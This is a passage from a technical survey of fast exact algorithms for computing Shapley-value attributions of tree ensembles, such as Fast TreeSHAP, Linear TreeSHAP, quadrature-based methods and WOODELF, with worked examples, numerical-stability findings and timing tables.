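| Probability from a logistic model or boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues, with the single-neuron construction |
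| Majority vote of trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues |
| Network with sigmoid or relu neurons | Hard | Hard | Hard | Marzouk and colleagues, with the two-relu construction |

The baseline and marginal columns match because a baseline is a background set with one row, and a larger set only multiplies the work by its number of rows. If the features are independent, the conditional game is the same as the marginal game, so the problems in the first six rows of the table can also be solved in polynomial time for the conditional game.

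## Faster tree algorithms, 2021 to 2026

Trees have exact polynomial-time algorithms for both the path-dependent and the marginal game, but these can still be slow. Path-dependent TreeSHAP takes time proportional to the square of a tree's depth, and interventional TreeSHAP goes through the whole background set again for every input it explains. Since 2021, researchers have reduced both running times. The new algorithms are meant to return the same Shapley values as the old ones for the same game, so a faster path-dependent algorithm can still give different attributions to trees that compute the same function.

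### Fast TreeSHAP and GPUTreeShap

An explained input affects a leaf's contribution only through the factors oᵢ, which are 1 if the input goes towards the leaf at every split on feature i and 0 otherwise. A path with d different features has 2ᵈ possible patterns of zeros and ones. Jilei Yang's Fast TreeSHAP (2021) computes Shapley values for the path-dependent game. Version 1 shortens the running time by a constant factor. Version 2 computes the weighted sums over subsets for every pattern in advance and stores them, so explaining an input mostly means looking them up.

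In the AND tree with x₁ at the root, only the leaf with output 1 contributes, so four patterns cover every input:

| Explained input | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| (1,0) | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| (0,1) | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| (0,0) | −0.20 | −0.20 |

*Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the memory needed for version 2's table as O(L2ᴰ) for a tree with L leaves and depth D. A complete tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves and needs about 65,000 entries, while one of depth 16 needs about 4.3 billion. Version 2 is therefore best for explaining many inputs with shallow trees. In a benchmark by Mohammadi and colleagues, it did not finish within five minutes on a forest of depth 20.

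GPUTreeShap, by Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2022), keeps the original path-dependent calculation and its O(TLD²) time complexity but runs it on a graphics processor (GPU). It breaks each tree into root-to-leaf paths and packs them into groups that the GPU processes in parallel. The released version cannot handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

### Linear TreeSHAP

Linear TreeSHAP removes one factor of D from the cost of the path-dependent game. For each leaf with output c, Yu and colleagues form a polynomial equivalent to

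c × ∏ (oⱼ + zⱼy), with the product over the different features j on the path.

As before, zⱼ is the fraction of training samples that go towards the leaf at the splits on j. When we multiply out the brackets, the coefficient of yᵏ is the total for all subsets with k absent features. To find the leaf's contribution to feature i, we leave out i's bracket, apply the Shapley weights to the coefficients, and multiply the result by oᵢ − zᵢ.

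For the leaf with output 1 in the AND tree, the polynomial is (1 + 0.5y)(1 + 0.8y). Removing feature 1's factor leaves 1 + 0.8y. Both Shapley weights are ½, so the weighted sum of the coefficients is 0.9, and multiplying by 1 − 0.5 gives the same 0.45 as before.

The original algorithm takes about D steps for each of up to D features at every leaf. Linear TreeSHAP adds up the polynomials of all the leaves below a branch and does the calculation once for that branch. Leaves with different numbers of features on their paths would need different Shapley weights. Multiplying a polynomial by 1 + y fixes this by adding a dummy feature, which doesn't change the other features' attributions. For example, (1 + 0.8y)(1 + y) = 1 + 1.8y + 0.8y², and the weights for three features, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, again give 0.9.

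A tree has about twice as many branches as leaves, and each branch takes O(D) steps, so the total is O(LD) per tree. To multiply and divide polynomials this quickly, the algorithm stores their values at D + 1 points instead of their coefficients. But the Shapley weights apply to the coefficients, so the algorithm has to recover the coefficients from the values.

### Exact algebra, inaccurate numbers

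Linear TreeSHAP's formula is exact, but recovering a polynomial's coefficients from its values magnifies the computer's rounding errors. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this magnification grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree, whichever real points it is evaluated at.

They measured it by checking efficiency. On random forests trained on simulated data, Linear TreeSHAP's largest violation was 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ with 10 leaves in the forest, about 10 with 10,000 leaves, and about 700 in a forest with 100,000. They also tested four text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep:

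| Algorithm | Largest violation of efficiency |
|---|---|
| TreeSHAP and Fast TreeSHAP | about 10⁹ |
| The `shapiq` library | about 10³⁰ |
| Linear TreeSHAP | 10¹⁸⁶ to 10²⁷¹ |
| QuadraSHAP (their own method) | at most 10⁻¹³ |

A random forest classifier normally outputs probabilities, so attributions that miss their total by a billion are useless.

The original TreeSHAP fails on deep trees for a related reason. It computes small numbers by subtracting large ones that are almost equal, which loses precision. For example, if a computer keeps seven digits, the result of 12,345.68 − 12,345.67 has only one meaningful digit. Wettenstein and colleagues saw TreeSHAP become unstable beyond a depth of 32 on a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Its rounding errors are small for shallow trees.

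### One integral per leaf

Three methods published in 2026 avoid the coefficients: TreeGrad-Shap (Li, Yu and Low), Quadrature-TreeSHAP (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu) and QuadraSHAP (Mohammadi and colleagues). For path-dependent trees, all three calculate the same integral.

Owen's diagonal formula gives that integral directly, as it did for the odds of a logistic model. When each feature is present with probability q, feature j's average factor in a leaf's game is qoⱼ + (1 − q)zⱼ, so the leaf contributes

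φᵢ = c (oᵢ − zᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∏ (qoⱼ + (1 − q)zⱼ) dq, with the product over the path's other features.

For the AND tree this gives

φ₁ = 0.5 × ∫₀¹ (q + 0.8(1 − q)) dq = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

φ₂ = 0.2 × ∫₀¹ (q + 0.5(1 − q)) dq = 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

Both integrands are straight lines, so their averages are their values at the midpoint. One evaluation at q = 0.5 gives each integral exactly.

If a path has d different features, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, and repeated splits on the same feature don't raise the degree. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with m points integrates every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1 exactly, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough.

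For example, take an AND of four independent features that each equal 1 half the time, and explain the input with all ones. Each feature gets

½ ∫₀¹ ((1 + q)/2)³ dq = 15/64, or about 0.234.

The two-point rule uses q ≈ 0.211 and q ≈ 0.789 with weights of ½. The integrand is about 0.222 at one point and 0.715 at the other. Their average is 0.469, and half of that is 0.234. A single point at q = 0.5 would give 0.211, which is too low.

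This calculation is also numerically stable. The factors lie between 0 and 1 and are positive at every quadrature point, so summing over the points doesn't require subtracting nearly equal numbers. The methods also add up the leaves below a branch, as Linear TreeSHAP does. With the number of points needed for an exact result, they take O(LD) time per tree.

### Are eight points always enough?

Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points, whatever the depth of the tree, which reduces the time to O(L) per tree. Eight points give exact results for paths with up to 16 different features. With more features the result is approximate, although Wettenstein and colleagues found no practical improvement from using more points. One of their models had up to 48 different features on a path, so an exact result would require 24 points. Across nine models, including that one, the eight-point results differed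 from TreeGrad-Shap's by at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The software returns single-precision numbers, which have a relative rounding error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Their tests don't rule out larger errors in unusual trees. Suppose a tree is a chain of 48 splits, each on a different feature. Each split sends 99% of the samples that reach it further along the chain. The leaf at the end outputs 1, and all the other leaves output 0. We explain an input that would leave the chain at every split. The mean output is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 0.617, and the prediction is 0, so each feature's exact attribution is −0.617/48, or about −0.01286. The integrand is proportional to (1 − q)⁴⁷, which is so steep near q = 0 that eight points underestimate the integral by about 1.9%. The attributions then add up to −0.606 instead of −0.617.

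The error is much smaller for an input that follows a long path. If the input stays on the path at all 48 splits, and each split sends 80% of the samples the same way, using eight points gives a relative error below one in ten million. Most trees should behave more like this than like the chain. Checking the efficiency property would reveal the chain's error.

For trees, QuadraSHAP uses enough points to make the result exact. For other models, it can calculate in advance how many points will keep the error below a chosen limit. The error bound depends on how much each feature's factor changes between absent and present. Setting a limit matters most for products with very many factors, such as the survival model whose exact explanations took about five minutes each. The exact calculation for that model needs 198,033 points. With an error limit of 10⁻⁶, 41 to 53 points are enough, and the average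 time falls to 0.36 seconds on the same GPU. These explanations use the marginal game with 30 background patients.

### Speed on the path-dependent game

Wettenstein and colleagues timed Quadrature-TreeSHAP on 12 XGBoost models, using an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 processor and an NVIDIA V100 GPU. These are measured times for three of the larger models, with 1,000 inputs explained for each.

| Model | Depth | TreeSHAP, CPU | Quadrature, CPU | GPUTreeShap | Quadrature, GPU |
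|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, 1,000 trees | 16 | 29.0 s | 7.7 s | 8.4 s | 2.7 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10,000 trees | 16 | 51.8 s | 5.6 s | 14.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 trees | 52 | 8.3 s | 0.8 s | too deep | 0.4 s |

On the CPU, the new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with the smallest gain on a small model of depth 6. XGBoost has since adopted it. The `shap` library uses XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, so many users will get the faster method without changing anything.

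Mohammadi and colleagues compared QuadraSHAP with the older methods on five text forests. They claim it was two to four times as fast as Linear TreeSHAP, but in their timings it was 1.1 to 3.8 times as fast. Accuracy is a better reason than speed to prefer QuadraSHAP. Their GPU code was faster than XGBoost's in 17 of 18 tests, and up to 62 times as fast. They attribute this to programming, because the mathematics is the same but XGBoost rebuilds and transfers its data on every call.

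### WOODELF and the whole background set

The algorithms described so far compute Shapley values faster for the path-dependent game. For the marginal game, the main obstacle is the size of the background set. With a million explained inputs and a million background rows, interventional TreeSHAP has to process a trillion pairs.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) introduces WOODELF, an algorithm that avoids the pairs. It describes each leaf by a Boolean formula that lists which features must be present and which must be absent, such as "age AND NOT sugar". WOODELF uses the same condition and the same leaf formula for attributions as interventional TreeSHAP, but it has an advantage because many background rows lead to the same condition.

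At a given leaf, a background row matters only through its pattern, which has a 1 for each path feature on which the row goes towards the leaf and a 0 for each other path feature. WOODELF works in three stages:

1. It counts how many background rows have each pattern.
2. For each possible pattern of an explained input, it adds up the attributions over all background patterns, weighted by their counts.
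3. It looks up each explained input's pattern and adds its stored attributions to the total.

The algorithm uses the background set only in the counting stage, so its running time grows with the number of explained inputs plus the number of background rows, rather than with their product. PLTreeSHAP (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) already scaled this way, but it was slower.

In the AND example, the leaf with output 1 needs only four counts, however many background rows there are. The explained input (1,1) has the pattern 11.

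| Background pattern | Feature 1's attribution | Share in the data | Share implied by cover, x₁ at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The last column shows how the same code solves the path-dependent game. WOODELF replaces the real pattern counts with products of the cover fractions, here 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2. These products treat the path's features as independent, which they are not in this data. Each pattern's attributions stay the same, so the whole difference between 0.30 and 0.45 comes from the shares.

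Nadel and Wettenstein report explaining three million rows of 127 features, using five million background rows, in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. They put the best earlier method at 44 minutes.

### From three to the depth to two to the depth

Adding up the attributions requires combining every pattern of the explained input with every background pattern. As in interventional TreeSHAP, each feature has four cases, and the one where the input and the background row both branch away from the leaf contributes nothing. The other three cases give 3ᴰ combinations for a path with D features, which is about 530,000 for 12 features and 14 million for 15.

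*WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) uses linearity to reduce this number. If both the input and the background row go towards the leaf on some feature, the leaf's game places no condition on that feature. Such a game is the sum of two others, one in which the feature must be present and one in which it must be absent. Its attributions are therefore the sum of theirs, so only those two cases need separate calculations.

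The AND example shows the saving for feature 1 at the input (1,1). Split the background shares by whether x₁ is 0 or 1:

- If feature 1 must be present, its attribution is 0.5 for x₂ = 0 and 1 for x₂ = 1. This applies to all rows, half of which have x₂ = 0, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.
- If feature 1 must be absent, its attribution is −0.5 for x₂ = 0 and −1 for x₂ = 1. This applies only to the rows with x₁ = 1, so the sum is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.45.

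The total is 0.30, as before. Rows with x₁ = 1 appear in both sums, where their contributions cancel.

Repeating this for every feature takes about D × 2ᴰ steps (about 49,000 for 12 features and 490,000 for 15) instead of 3ᴰ. WOODELF-HD also merges repeated splits on the same feature and processes one leaf at a time, which saves memory.

The developers tested it on 118,108 transactions from the IEEE-CIS fraud data, with all 472,432 training rows as the background set. The models were LightGBM classifiers with 100 trees. The CPU runs had 50 gigabytes of memory, and the GPU was an NVIDIA T4. Times marked "est." are extrapolated from measurements with 10 background rows for `shap` and from measurements of one tree for the other marked entries.

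| Depth | `shap` | PLTreeSHAP | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD, CPU | WOODELF-HD, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days (est.) | 186 s | 12 s | 14 s | 18 s |
| 12 | 97 days (est.) | 3.8 hours | 58 min | 104 s | 99 s |
| 15 | 134 days (est.) | 12.8 hours (est.) | 36 hours (est.) | 285 s | 171 s |
| 18 | 173 days (est.) | out of memory | out of memory | 24 min | 4.6 min |
| 21 | 209 days (est.) | out of memory | out of memory | 3 hours | 12 min |

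The paper's main speedups are 33 times at depth 12 and 162 times at depth 15. The first compares two measured times, but the second relies on the estimate for PLTreeSHAP.

For trees of moderate depth, there is now little reason to use only 100 background rows when explaining the marginal game. By the same extrapolation, `shap` would need about half an hour for 100 background rows at depth 12, while WOODELF-HD uses all 472,432 rows in under two minutes. In the AND example, increasing a random background set from 100 rows to that size would reduce the standard error of feature 1's attribution from 0.033 to about 0.0005.

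Very deep trees remain difficult because each additional feature on a path roughly doubles the work, and LightGBM sets no depth limit by default. Wettenstein and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm for the marginal game can avoid both the exponential dependence on depth and the product of the two data set sizes.

### Costs side by side

Here K is the number of explained inputs, R the number of background rows, T the number of trees and F the number of features. L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and D is the largest depth of any tree. The memory column excludes the model and the original data.

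| Algorithm | Game | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, Fast TreeSHAP v1 | Path-dependent | O(KTLD²) | O(D² + F) |
| Fast TreeSHAP v2 | Path-dependent | O(TL2ᴰD + KTLD) | O(L2ᴰ) |
| Linear TreeSHAP | Path-dependent | O(KTLD) | O(D² + F) |
| Quadrature, exact number of points | Path-dependent | O(KTLD) | O(D² + F) |
| Quadrature, eight points | Path-dependent | O(KTL) | O(D + F) |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Marginal | O(KRTL) | O(D² + F) |
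| WOODELF | Marginal | O(RTL + KTLD + TL3ᴰD) | O(L3ᴰD + K(F + L) + RL) |
| WOODELF-HD | Marginal | O(RTL + KTLD + TL2ᴰD²) | O(2ᴰD + K(F + D) + RD) |

WOODELF and WOODELF-HD also solve the path-dependent game, without the terms in R. For that game, WOODELF-HD was faster than `shap` up to tree depth 18 and slower from depth 21.

### Interactions between features

Some of these algorithms also compute Shapley interaction values, which measure how much the effect of one feature depends on another. With two features, the interaction is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). TreeSHAP-IQ, published in 2024 by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, extended Linear TreeSHAP's polynomials to interactions among any number of features. Its running time grows with the number of possible feature groups in the whole data set, even though each path contains only some of the features.

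Quadrature-TreeSHAP considers only the features on each path. For a pair of features, it multiplies the leaf's output by both features' differences, (o₁ − z₁)(o₂ − z₂), and integrates the factors of the remaining features. Each extra feature in the group lowers the degree of the polynomial by one, so interactions never need more quadrature points than single attributions. For pairs, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, although GPUTreeShap was faster on 3 of 11 models. For groups of six features in a model of forest cover types, it was about 1,200 times as fast as TreeSHAP-IQ in a test on a single input.

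WOODELF-HD computes pairwise interactions for the marginal game. On the fraud data with 10,000 explained inputs, it took 111 seconds at depth 12, while WOODELF took 2.2 hours. WOODELF-HD ran out of memory at depth 21.

The choice of game can matter even more for interactions than for single attributions. In the AND example at (1,1), the interaction is 0.1 in the path-dependent game, whichever feature is at the root. It is 0.4 in the marginal game and −0.2 in the conditional game.
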